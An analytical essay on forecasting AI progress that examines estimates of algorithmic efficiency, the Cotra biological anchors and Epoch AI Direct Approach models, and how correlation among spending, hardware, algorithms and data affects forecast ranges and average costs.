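### Why estimates of algorithmic efficiency differ so much

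Estimates of algorithmic progress start at about threefold a year. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of running a model at a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of five to ten a year, and attributed about threefold a year to better algorithms. For training, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50.

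To get this estimate, they first placed 179 models on a single capability scale, using results from 38 benchmarks. (The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same approach.) They then assumed that

C = k ln F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is the capability gained from extra compute, and b is the quality of its algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k).

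The difficulty is measuring k. Larger models usually have better algorithms too, so comparing models from different years mixes the two effects. Ho and colleagues needed groups of models that differed in compute but shared the same training method. They found three, all from Meta and with four models each:

| Models used to measure k | k | Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
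| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold (2 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold (1 to 10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold (7 to 50) |

These small differences in k have large effects. Since b is whatever capability compute doesn't explain, we can substitute C − k ln F for b and get

yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency = exp(ΔC/k) ÷ yearly growth in compute

Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year. If training compute grew fivefold a year, a k of 0.20 implies that algorithmic efficiency grew about threefold a year, and a k of 0.12 implies about twentyfold. They couldn't explain why LLaMA 3.1 gave such a low k and were suspicious of the result, but had no strong reason to exclude it.

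The models within each group share both training data and methods, so b includes improvements in data as well as algorithms. F excludes the compute a model uses to answer questions. This omission has mattered more since late 2024, because every model that has since advanced the frontier in Ho and colleagues' data is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rose from sixfold to ninefold. The formula also assumes the same saving for small and large runs, which may be wrong.

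A twentyfold yearly gain doesn't necessarily bring a milestone closer than a threefold gain. A lower k makes effective compute grow faster, but each further step in capability then takes more effective compute. As long as physical compute keeps growing at its past rate, capability rises by 0.55 units a year whatever the value of k. The value matters when that growth rate changes. If physical compute stopped growing, capability would rise by 0.23 units a year with a k of 0.20 and by 0.36 with a k of 0.12. A milestone 1.65 units away, which would take three years on the current trend, would then take about seven years with the higher k and a little under five with the lower.

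Researchers estimate algorithmic progress as the part of capability growth that compute doesn't explain, so overestimating compute growth leads them to underestimate algorithmic growth. At Ho and colleagues' average k of 0.168, compute growth of fourfold a year implies algorithmic growth of 6.6-fold, and compute growth of sixfold implies 4.4-fold. Effective compute grows about 26-fold in both cases. A forecaster who draws the two growth rates independently will sometimes combine two high values or two low ones, which is inconsistent with the capability data at that k. This negative correlation comes entirely from the estimation method and would exist even if compute and algorithms didn't influence each other.

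### Trends, surprises and correlation

Spending on training and demand for chips share at least one cause, external financing. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in computing infrastructure in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt financing the construction, and lenders provided much of it before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026. If they had refused, Anthropic would probably have had to cut both its training plans and its demand for chips. The largest cloud companies are also becoming more dependent on lenders. In June 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

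A shared cause is a reason to expect correlation, but it doesn't say how strong the correlation is. The obvious way to measure it is to correlate the two series, but that gives the wrong answer when both are rising. Suppose spending grows by an average of 0.40 orders of magnitude a year and hardware price-performance by 0.15. The table shows four invented years of growth, with two versions of hardware progress:

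| | Spending | Hardware, version A | Hardware, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in year 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Growth in year 2 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Growth in year 3 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Growth in year 4 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Correlation of levels with spending | | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Correlation of yearly growth with spending | | 0 | −1 |

The levels are running totals that start from zero. They correlate at 0.98 in both versions only because they all rise over time. In version A, a good year for spending doesn't help predict how hardware does that year, while in version B it always coincides with a bad year for hardware.

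A forecast already includes average growth, so the width of its range depends on whether departures from that average happen at the same time. In the example, the combined yearly growth of spending and hardware has a standard deviation of 0.11 orders of magnitude in version A and 0.05 in version B. A forecaster who used the correlation of 0.98 would get 0.15, which is three times the correct value for version B.

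Strictly speaking, a surprise is the difference between the outcome and an earlier forecast. In February 2026, Epoch AI projected that the largest cloud companies would spend $155.1 billion on capital expenditures in the first quarter, and they spent $156.1 billion. Spending rose 11% from the previous quarter, but the surprise was only 0.6%. Few data series have past forecasts to compare against, so analysts usually have to use departures from average growth instead. This method counts even expected changes as surprises, such as the launch of a chip that Nvidia had announced long before.

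In Epoch AI's quarterly figures, the correlation between the logarithms of spending on AI chips and of price-performance is 0.77 in levels but −0.76 in quarterly changes. Spending rose from $3.8 billion at the start of 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025. It grew fastest in 2023, when most of the money went on the same chip, Nvidia's H100. Price-performance grew fastest from late 2024, after spending growth had slowed.

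The −0.76 correlation is not safe to use in a forecast either. It rests on 11 quarterly changes, and without the first two it weakens to −0.63, with a 95% interval that includes zero. Epoch AI's series also gives every chip except the H100 a single price for all quarters, so it wouldn't show a surge in demand raising the price of any other chip already on sale. Such price increases would be one of the main ways for higher spending to reduce price-performance. Pricing errors also create a negative correlation by themselves, because an overestimated price makes spending look higher and performance per dollar look lower.

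Algorithms and hardware seem to have sped up at about the same time. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability grew by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards, and price-performance began its rapid rise later that year. The investment boom that followed ChatGPT could have caused both, or the timing could be chance. The two have coincided only once, and the acceleration in capability is uncertain. When Ho and colleagues ran their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average.

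Ten years of annual data contain only ten surprises per driver. If the measured correlation between two drivers' surprises were 0.3, the cost engineers' default, the 95% interval would run from about −0.4 to 0.8. Excluding zero at the same measured correlation would take about 44 years of data. Quarterly data add less information than the number of observations suggests, because a single chip generation can drive price-performance for a year or more.

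## Forecasts that project each driver separately

Two influential forecasts of transformative AI projected spending, hardware and algorithms separately and specified no correlation among the three. Ajeya Cotra wrote the first in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, and Epoch AI published the second, the Direct Approach model, in 2023. Forecasters have since moved to other methods, but both models are simple enough to show where correlation between drivers would enter a forecast and how much it would matter.

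### Biological anchors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) asked when a developer could afford the compute to train a transformative model. It estimated how much compute the training would need with 2020 algorithms, and how much a developer could buy in each later year, after allowing for better algorithms. The probability that a developer could afford the training by a given year is the probability that the requirement is below the amount available.

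Nobody had trained such a model, so Cotra used the human brain as a guide to the requirement. Her main formula was

training FLOP = F × H × number of horizons

A subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in a second, and F is the computation it performs in that time. Cotra put F at about 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain. H, the effective horizon length, is the number of subjective seconds it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. The number of horizons needed for training grows with the model's parameter count, which she put at about 3 × 10¹⁴.

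If training takes 10¹⁴ horizons and the length of each, H, is one subjective second, the run needs 10³⁰ FLOP. If H is a million seconds, or about 12 days, the run needs 10³⁶ FLOP. Cotra thought every value of H from one second to several years was plausible, and called H her biggest source of uncertainty.

She therefore considered several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight. Epoch AI's summary of the report gives these medians:

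| Anchor | Basis for the requirement | Median FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network | A model about as powerful as the brain, with a short, medium or long horizon | 10³², 3 × 10³⁴ or 10³⁷ | 65% in all |
| Genome | The same, but with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
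| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covered the possibility that all the anchors were far too low.

Cotra made simpler projections, assuming that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the compute requirement every two to three years. Spending on the largest run would double every two years after 2025, until it reached 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. Together, these rates increase effective compute by about 0.39 orders of magnitude, or 2.5-fold, a year. Suppose the largest run in 2025 uses 10²⁷ FLOP and the true requirement is the medium-horizon anchor's 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. The gap of 7.5 orders of magnitude then closes in about 19 years, provided no driver reaches its ceiling first.

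With the full range of requirements, the model gave an 8% chance that the compute would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. In 2022 she moved her own median to 2040.

Nearly all of this spread comes from the requirement. Marius Hobbhahn, a researcher quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, objected that the model was overconfident because Cotra used single values for inputs such as the rate at which compute prices halve. Inputs fixed at single values can't be correlated, so the model didn't address how the drivers move together. It did include one link between its parts, in that the ceiling on algorithmic progress depended on the anchor.

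Cotra also published conservative and aggressive versions of the forecast. Varying inputs this way can add a strong, unstated assumption about correlation. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar (2023) replaced some of the inputs with values from superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, who took part in a 2022 tournament. Their median inputs gave a 20% chance of affordable compute by 2050 and moved the overall median to about 2090. Hadshar then set all the replaced inputs to their conservative ends together, which gave 7%, and to their aggressive ends together, which gave 32%. The range from 7% to 32% applies if the errors are perfectly correlated, and would be narrower if they were independent.

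The model did not include events such as wars, market crashes or new laws. Cotra recognised that regulation and other unforeseen obstacles could make its near-term probabilities too high, but she allowed for this by judgement rather than in the model.

### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI kept the structure of Cotra's forecast but replaced the brain with a scaling law. The law came from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and people call it the Chinchilla law after a model trained to test it:

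L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments. E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because human writing is not fully predictable. L − E therefore measures how much the model's text differs statistically from human text.

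To turn this gap into a milestone, Epoch AI imagined a judge who reads a scientific text and decides whether a human or a model wrote it. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* explains the rule in terms of how much text the judge needs to be 90% sure. On average, each token shifts the natural logarithm of the judge's odds by L − E. Going from even odds to 90% certainty takes a shift of ln 9, about 2.2, so an ideal judge needs about 2.2 ÷ (L − E) tokens, or about 220 tokens if the gap is 0.01.

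Human judges are slower, so Epoch AI multiplied the ideal figure by a slowdown factor with a median of 53. The human judge in this example would therefore need about 11,700 tokens, compared with about 5,600 in a typical scientific paper. The Direct Approach assumes that a model is as competent as a human scientist if its text can pass as human for long enough. Epoch AI's 80% range for that length was 2,000 to 222,000 tokens.

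At 21,000 tokens, near the middle of that range, the gap has to shrink to about 0.0055. With the central values of the constants and the usual approximation that training takes 6 × N × D FLOP, a training run needs at least roughly 10³⁴ FLOP to reach that gap.

Epoch AI treated this as a soft upper bound, because AI might automate science without imitating scientists so closely. It therefore reduced the distance from 10²⁵ FLOP, measured in orders of magnitude, to five-sevenths, so 10³⁴ FLOP becomes about 3 × 10³¹. It also lowered the probability of low compute requirements, because training runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP had not produced transformative AI.

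The forecast is very sensitive to the length of text used in the test. Under the scaling law's central values, requiring ten times as many tokens multiplies the compute needed by about three million. When Convergence Analysis raised the range for text length tenfold in the interactive model, the median arrival date moved from 2033 to 2057.

### How the Direct Approach treated dependence

Epoch AI used Monte Carlo simulation and published a specification of what it drew in each run:

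| Part of the model | Drawn at random | Fixed or taken from earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Growth in spending, growth of the world economy, largest share of world output that one run could cost | Starting cost of $60 million |
| Hardware | Yearly gain from specialised chips | Chip price of $5,000, baseline projection of chip speed |
| Algorithms | Yearly progress in computer vision, a multiplier to convert it to transformative models, a ceiling | None |
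| Requirement | Length of text, slowdown factor, constants of the scaling law | The adjustment by five-sevenths |

The specification gives each random input its own distribution and mentions no correlation between any two, so as written the draws are independent. This includes world economic growth and growth in AI spending, although a recession would probably lower both. These two interact only when spending approaches its ceiling, which is a share of world output.

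Each simulation in the model draws the growth rate of spending once and uses it for every year, so a run that starts with slow growth keeps growing slowly until the ceiling limits spending. Growth rates are therefore perfectly correlated from year to year within a driver but uncorrelated between drivers, and no event can interrupt them.

Adding such an event to this model could produce a misleading result because of how the hardware calculation sets a chip's working life. Epoch AI assumed that developers replace chips faster when new ones improve quickly, so a chip's working life in years is 1.2 ÷ (yearly growth in chip speed + 0.1). At 30% growth a chip lasts three years, and with no growth it lasts twelve. The formula was reasonable for smooth trends, but if we add an event that stops chip progress, the FLOP a dollar buys immediately quadruples, because the same chip is now counted as working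 four times as long. Without the halt, 30% yearly growth would take more than five years to produce the same gain.

In *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*, Hadshar (2023) reports that the Direct Approach model's original inputs gave a median of 2036 for transformative AI, with a 70% chance by 2050 and an 80% chance by 2100. When she substituted the tournament's forecasts, the experts' numbers moved the median to 2052 and the superforecasters' to 2065, mostly because both groups expected much slower growth in spending and algorithmic efficiency.

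Drawing each driver independently also makes slow growth in both very unlikely. The superforecasters expected spending to grow by 6.4% to 11% a year and algorithmic efficiency to grow by 0.09 to 0.20 orders of magnitude a year. Epoch AI's original 80% ranges began at 34% and 0.21, so each driver had at most a 10% chance of growing as slowly as the superforecasters expected. With independent draws, both grow that slowly in at most 1% of simulations. Someone who thinks a loss of investor interest would slow both spending and algorithmic progress should give that outcome more than 1%.

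Even so, adding correlation would not have changed the model's overall range much. Under the published distributions, growth in spending and algorithms over ten years has a combined standard deviation of about 2.6 orders of magnitude if they are independent and 3.1 if they are perfectly correlated, ignoring the ceilings. The effective compute required for the milestone has a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude from the text length and the slowdown factor alone. Including it brings the totals to 5.6 and 5.9. Correlation between drivers matters far more when a forecaster has a good idea of the compute requirement.

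### What replaced these models

The Direct Approach's median date has changed several times. Epoch AI raised its ranges for investment growth and algorithmic progress in October 2023, which moved the median earlier. Convergence Analysis got 2033 from the interactive model in 2024, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives about the same year as of March 2026. Epoch AI's written documentation now shows 2029. The scaling law also needed correction. Epoch AI tried to reproduce DeepMind's fit in 2024 and found that it didn't match the data. When Convergence Analysis put Epoch AI's corrected values into a separate version of the code, the median moved from 2054 to 2044.

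Algorithmic progress turned out to be the weakest input to the biological anchors forecast. Cotra's rate amounts to about 1.3-fold progress a year, while Astral Codex Ten, using Epoch AI's estimates, puts actual progress at threefold a year. Cotra had warned that she spent the least time on this part of the forecast.

Later models changed both halves of the calculation. Tom Davidson's 2023 model kept Cotra's estimates of the compute requirement but made progress depend on growing research spending, which gave a median of 2043, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). Davidson's model and Epoch AI's later GATE model also let AI speed up the research that improves it. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) also replaces the brain comparison with an extrapolation of METR's time horizons to estimate the effective compute needed for advanced AI, on the grounds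 that benchmark trends are now better evidence than biology.

These are improvements, especially the use of measured capabilities. A small forecast with a fixed requirement shows most clearly how they affect the importance of correlation.

### A worked forecast with a shared event

All the inputs in this example are illustrative. Spending and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, while hardware price-performance improves by a factor of 1.4. The rates for hardware and algorithms are close to the estimates cited in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Reaching the milestone requires 10,000 times today's effective compute.

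In orders of magnitude, yearly growth is 0.477 + 0.146 + 0.477 = 1.100. The milestone arrives after 4 ÷ 1.100 = 3.6 years.

Now give each driver a 25% chance of growing at half its logarithmic rate from the start until the milestone. Spending and algorithms would then each grow 1.73-fold a year instead of threefold, and price-performance 1.18-fold instead of 1.4-fold. If the three risks are independent, all of them stay away with a probability of 0.75³, or 42%. The other combinations follow in the same way:

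| Drivers that slow down | Probability if independent | Growth per year (orders of magnitude) | Arrival (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | 1.10 | 3.6 |
| Hardware only | 14.1% | 1.03 | 3.9 |
| Spending only, or algorithms only | 28.1% | 0.86 | 4.6 |
| Hardware and one other | 9.4% | 0.79 | 5.1 |
| Spending and algorithms | 4.7% | 0.62 | 6.4 |
| All three | 1.6% | 0.55 | 7.3 |

The milestone arrives on time in 42% of cases and takes more than six years in 6%. Hardware has little effect on the timing because it contributes only 13% of the growth. The milestone takes more than six years only when spending growth and algorithmic progress slow down together.

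Suppose instead that a single event with a 25% chance slows all three drivers, as in the risk driver method from cost engineering. Each driver is as likely to slow down as before, but only two outcomes remain. The milestone arrives on time in 75% of cases and after 7.3 years in the other 25%.

Reality may well lie between these extremes. Let the shared event have a 12.5% chance, and add a separate risk of about 14% to each driver so that its total chance of slowing down remains 25%. The correlation between any two drivers' slowdowns is then 0.43, and the results are also in between:

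| Source of the slowdowns | On time | Later than six years | Average arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent risks | 42% | 6% | 4.3 years |
| Shared event and separate risks | 55% | 14% | 4.4 years |
| One shared event | 75% | 25% | 4.5 years |

Compared with independent risks, the shared event makes both an on-time arrival and a long delay more likely. It also brings the median forward from 3.9 years to 3.6, because independent risks are more likely to cause at least a short delay. Anyone who compared only the medians would see an earlier arrival and miss the higher risk of a long delay.

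Average growth is 0.96 orders of magnitude a year in all three rows, but the average arrival time differs. Arrival time is the requirement divided by the growth rate, so halving the rate doubles the wait, and combining the slowdowns in one scenario adds more delay than spreading them across several.

The example assumes that a slowdown lasts until the milestone. If the shared event halved growth for only one year, effective compute would fall 0.55 orders of magnitude behind, and the milestone would arrive half a year late instead of 3.6 years late.

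### Correlation and the average cost of a run

In a cost estimate that adds up items, correlation widens the range but leaves the average alone. In a forecast that multiplies factors, it also moves the average. We can see this by asking what a run would have to cost to reach the milestone in year four. Spending growth drops out of this question, since the cost depends on hardware and algorithms:

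cost relative to today's run = 10,000 ÷ (gain in price-performance × gain in algorithmic efficiency)

After four years on trend, price-performance has improved by 1.4⁴ = 3.84 and algorithmic efficiency by 3⁴ = 81. The run costs 10,000 ÷ 311, or 32 times as much as today's. If algorithms grow at half their logarithmic rate, they gain only a factor of nine, and the cost rises steeply:

| Drivers that slow down | Probability if independent | Probability with one shared event | Cost relative to today's run |
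|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56.25% | 75% | 32 |
| Hardware only | 18.75% | 0 | 63 |
| Algorithms only | 18.75% | 0 | 289 |
| Both | 6.25% | 25% | 567 |

The average cost is about 120 times today's if the risks are independent and about 166 times if one event causes both. If today's run costs $500 million, those averages are $60 billion and $83 billion. The median is 32 times today's cost in both cases.

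The reason is a general rule about averages. For any two uncertain quantities X and Y,

average of X × Y = average of X × average of Y + covariance of X and Y

Here X is the cost multiplier from hardware and Y is the cost multiplier from algorithms. Their covariance is zero when the risks are independent, but a shared event makes it positive because both multipliers are then high at the same time.

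When both quantities are log-normal and their logarithms follow a joint bell curve, the correction has a simple form. Let σ₁ and σ₂ be the standard deviations of their natural logarithms and ρ the correlation between those logarithms. The variance of the logarithm of the product is σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂. A log-normal quantity's average contains half of this variance as an exponent, so correlation multiplies the average of the product by

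exp(ρσ₁σ₂)

If σ₁ and σ₂ are both 1, each quantity has an 80% range from about 0.28 to 3.6 times its median. A correlation of 0.5 then raises the average of the product by 65%, and a correlation of −0.5 lowers it by 39%. If both standard deviations are 0.25, a correlation of 0.5 raises the average by only 3%. As a rough check on the worked example, the formula gives a 32% increase in average cost from the shared event, compared with the exact 39%. The figures differ because each driver in the example either slows down or doesn't, so the drivers aren't log-normal.

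The correction grows quickly with the length of the forecast. Suppose two yearly growth rates each have a standard deviation of 0.1 orders of magnitude, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. If the errors persist, as they do in the Direct Approach model, σ₁ and σ₂ grow in proportion to time, so their product grows with the square of time. The correlation then raises the average of the product of the two drivers by 3% after one year and 53% after four, and multiplies it by 14 after ten. By that point the average mostly reflects a few extreme outcomes, and a median with a range is more useful.

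The averages of 120 and 166 also include runs that nobody would pay for. In the worked example, spending grows 81-fold in four years if it stays on trend and ninefold if it slows, so a run costing 289 or 567 times today's doesn't happen by year four. Among runs that projected spending would cover, the average cost is about 40 times today's with independent risks and 32 times with a shared event. Correlation now lowers the average because the shared event removes the moderately expensive runs and leaves only those in which everything went well.

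### An event with opposite effects

Suppose a compute shortage halves the logarithmic growth rate of spending because developers can't get the chips they want. Researchers respond by working harder on algorithmic efficiency, and its logarithmic growth rate rises by a quarter. Price-performance stays on trend. These effects are also illustrative, and a shortage could instead slow algorithmic research by leaving too few chips for experiments.

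Yearly growth becomes 0.239 + 0.146 + 0.596 = 0.981 orders of magnitude, and the milestone arrives after 4.1 years, compared with 4.6 years without the response from researchers. Faster algorithmic progress makes up for a little more than half of the one-year delay. To cancel the whole delay, algorithmic growth would have to rise by half, since spending and algorithms contribute equally in this example.

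Scarce chips would probably become more expensive as well. If the shortage also halved growth in price-performance, arrival would slip to 4.4 years.

By contrast, the shortage lowers the cost of reaching the milestone in year four. If price-performance stays on trend, algorithmic efficiency has improved by a factor of 243 by then instead of 81, so the necessary training run costs 11 times as much as today's instead of 32 times. But spending has grown only ninefold, so developers can't quite afford it yet.

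## How compute growth, algorithmic progress and data depend on one another

In the chip-shortage example, researchers improved algorithms faster because chips were scarce. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model the opposite possibility in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, that having less compute for experiments slows algorithmic progress. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

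### Deriving the link from compute to algorithms

The model has two equations. The first makes the time horizon depend on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the 50% time horizon, A is algorithmic efficiency, C is training compute, and F can be any smooth function. The second is a standard equation from the economics of ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed at which algorithms improve, and E is the compute used for experiments. A higher λ means extra experiments help more. A higher β means improvements become harder to find as algorithms get better. The equation leaves out research staff.

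The result follows in four steps, where "growth" means the yearly change in a quantity's logarithm:

1. Suppose 1% more effective compute lengthens the horizon by ε%. Then growth of Y = ε × (growth of A + growth of C).
2. Dividing the second equation by A shows that growth of A is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. This ratio settles at a constant value only if λ × growth of E = β × growth of A, so growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E.
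3. If training and experiments each take a fixed share of a company's R&D compute, C and E both grow as fast as the total. Then growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute.
4. The horizon and R&D compute both grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025, so ε must have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving compute growth halves horizon growth.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at about 0.45 and cite a figure of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. If compute quadruples every year, these values imply that the horizon doubles every 6.8 months, close to the seven months METR measured for 2019 to 2025. If compute only doubles every year, half the growth rate on a logarithmic scale, the horizon doubles every 13.6 months.

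A forecaster who accepts this model can't sample compute growth and algorithmic growth independently, because in the long run one determines the other. In the earlier worked forecast, halving the logarithmic growth of spending delayed the milestone from 3.6 years to 4.6. If algorithmic growth also falls in the same proportion as compute growth, the milestone moves to 5.9 years.

A slowdown in compute growth takes time to affect algorithmic progress, however. Suppose λ is 1 and experimental compute stops growing after years of quadrupling annually. Algorithmic efficiency would still improve 2.3-fold over the next year, compared with 3.7-fold on trend. A shortage of a few months would therefore slow algorithmic progress much less than a lasting slowdown would.

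### What the evidence supports so far

AI models within one family share their algorithms and differ mainly in compute. If the model is right, plotting the logarithm of the horizon against the logarithm of compute should give each family a straight line with the same slope. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on 30 data points from Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, mostly using horizons inferred from benchmark scores. A single slope explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after they gave each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level.

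The largest models did somewhat worse than the line predicts. Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which may have left the largest one short of data. When Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's compute with the least compute that could have reached the same loss, R² rose to 0.949. A curve that flattens at high compute fitted better still, with an R² of 0.972.

This is decent evidence for the first equation, though it comes from only two families. It has no bearing on the second, because algorithms don't change within a family. Someone who thinks algorithms improve threefold a year regardless of compute would expect the same straight lines. The dependence between compute and algorithms is still an assumption, and historical trends can't confirm it because both rose steadily.

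Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections, which The Information reported in September 2025. Compute growth in these projections slows from about 2028. In the forecast, this slowdown delays AI reaching a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

Harder milestones slip further because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. If the doubling time rises from seven months to 14, each remaining doubling takes seven months longer, so a milestone four doublings away arrives over two years late and one eight doublings away arrives almost five years late. The flattening curve makes the delays longer, increasing the delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven.

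Leaving out research staff makes only a modest difference, at least while the researchers are human. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues gave labour a weight of two-thirds in research and assumed that OpenAI's staff would keep growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But the model assumes that labour alone cannot drive progress, and if AI systems did the research, the supply of labour could grow much faster than 1.6-fold a year.

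The assumption of a constant trend looks weaker. METR's later fits show the horizon growing faster since 2024. If ε and λ/β stayed the same, compute growth would have to rise from fourfold to about elevenfold a year for the doubling time to fall from seven months to four. With price-performance improving 1.4-fold a year, the growth in compute spending at OpenAI and Anthropic buys only about four to six times as much compute each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also notes a recent year in which capabilities improved without much growth in training compute. Something other than compute must have contributed, perhaps better data or the training of reasoning models.

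OpenAI's spending plans have also grown since the forecast. A bigger budget brings every milestone forward by a fixed amount, but the delay shrinks only if spending also keeps *growing* quickly for longer. Longer lead times may prevent that. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it, because the company has to build data centres, then power plants, and eventually chip factories. That would move a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. The estimate started from growth of 2.2-fold a year at OpenAI, and the company's spending has since grown faster, so the slowdown hasn't shown up yet.

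### Algorithms that work better at scale

Compute may also drive algorithmic progress more directly, if some algorithms save a larger share of compute in larger runs. Algorithmic efficiency then varies with compute instead of being a single multiplier, and it rises whenever developers train bigger models, even without new algorithms.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed known improvements from a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older type of network, the improvements cut it by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate savings would have predicted 21.7. The improvements partly overlap, so even within algorithmic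 progress the savings don't simply multiply.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes. To reach an easy performance threshold, the LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer, and to reach a harder one it needed 29 times as much. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the total gain since 2012 was 3,360-fold:

| Change | Saving at 2023 compute | Does it grow with scale? |
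|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold | Yes |
| Rebalancing model size and data (the Chinchilla law) | 3.7-fold | Yes |
| Everything else they included | 2.6-fold | No |

At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over the same period may have been only 20-fold.

The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on how fast compute grows and on which algorithm serves as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency of modern transformers relative to LSTMs rises 63% a year simply because training runs grow about fourfold a year. If compute only doubled each year, the figure would be about 28%. Measured against ordinary transformers, this yearly gain is zero. A forecaster who estimates how many FLOP today's models would need to reach a milestone, then applies a growth rate measured against LSTMs, will expect the milestone too early.

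The weak point is the extrapolation. Epoch AI points out that the experiments stopped below 10¹⁸ FLOP (10¹⁷ for LSTMs), so the extrapolation spans about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues concede that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. An earlier statistical study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), credited the transformer with a sevenfold saving in compute, or about 20% of all progress on a logarithmic scale, and found no clear slowdown after its introduction. It acknowledged that this estimate could understate the transformer's role if the architecture made it easier to use more compute.

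Better data is the main rival explanation. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer text cut the compute needed to reach a given test score by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, since simply adding a recipe effect and a data effect explained 88% of the variation in scores. Beren Millidge had already argued, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, that most of the progress forecasters attribute to algorithms comes from data.

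Both explanations may be partly right. Patel and Han worked at a scale too small for some model improvements to help, and they suspect that careful filtering helps small models more than large ones. But the two explanations imply different correlations. If the gains come from scale, a compute slowdown reduces measured algorithmic progress immediately. If they come from data, progress could continue through a chip shortage but would slow when developers ran out of text to filter.

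### Data as a fourth driver

The Chinchilla law also ties the amount of data to the amount of compute, because the best balance is about 20 training tokens (D) per parameter (N). Substituting N = D/20 into the usual 6 × N × D FLOP for a training run gives

D = √(20C ÷ 6) ≈ 1.8 × √C

Data therefore has to double whenever compute quadruples. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of Grok 4, would use about 41 trillion tokens, and a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use about 820 trillion.

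Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) estimates that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, with a range of 100 trillion to 3,000 trillion. At 20 tokens per parameter, 500 trillion tokens are enough for a training run of about 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Runs would reach that limit in early 2029 if their compute kept growing fourfold a year from Grok 4's level and all of it went to learning from text. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) similarly projected that models would use roughly the whole stock of public human text sometime between 2026 and 2032.

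Developers reach the data limit sooner with sparse models, which many now train and which use only some of their parameters for each token. According to the forum post *Slowdown After 2028*, 240 tokens per parameter may be best for these models. At that ratio, the same 500 trillion tokens would support only about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which the fourfold trend reaches in 2027. Developers can make up for this by repeating data. The post cites a result that they can use the same data about five times with little loss in performance, and because compute grows with the square of the data, five passes raise the limit 25-fold.

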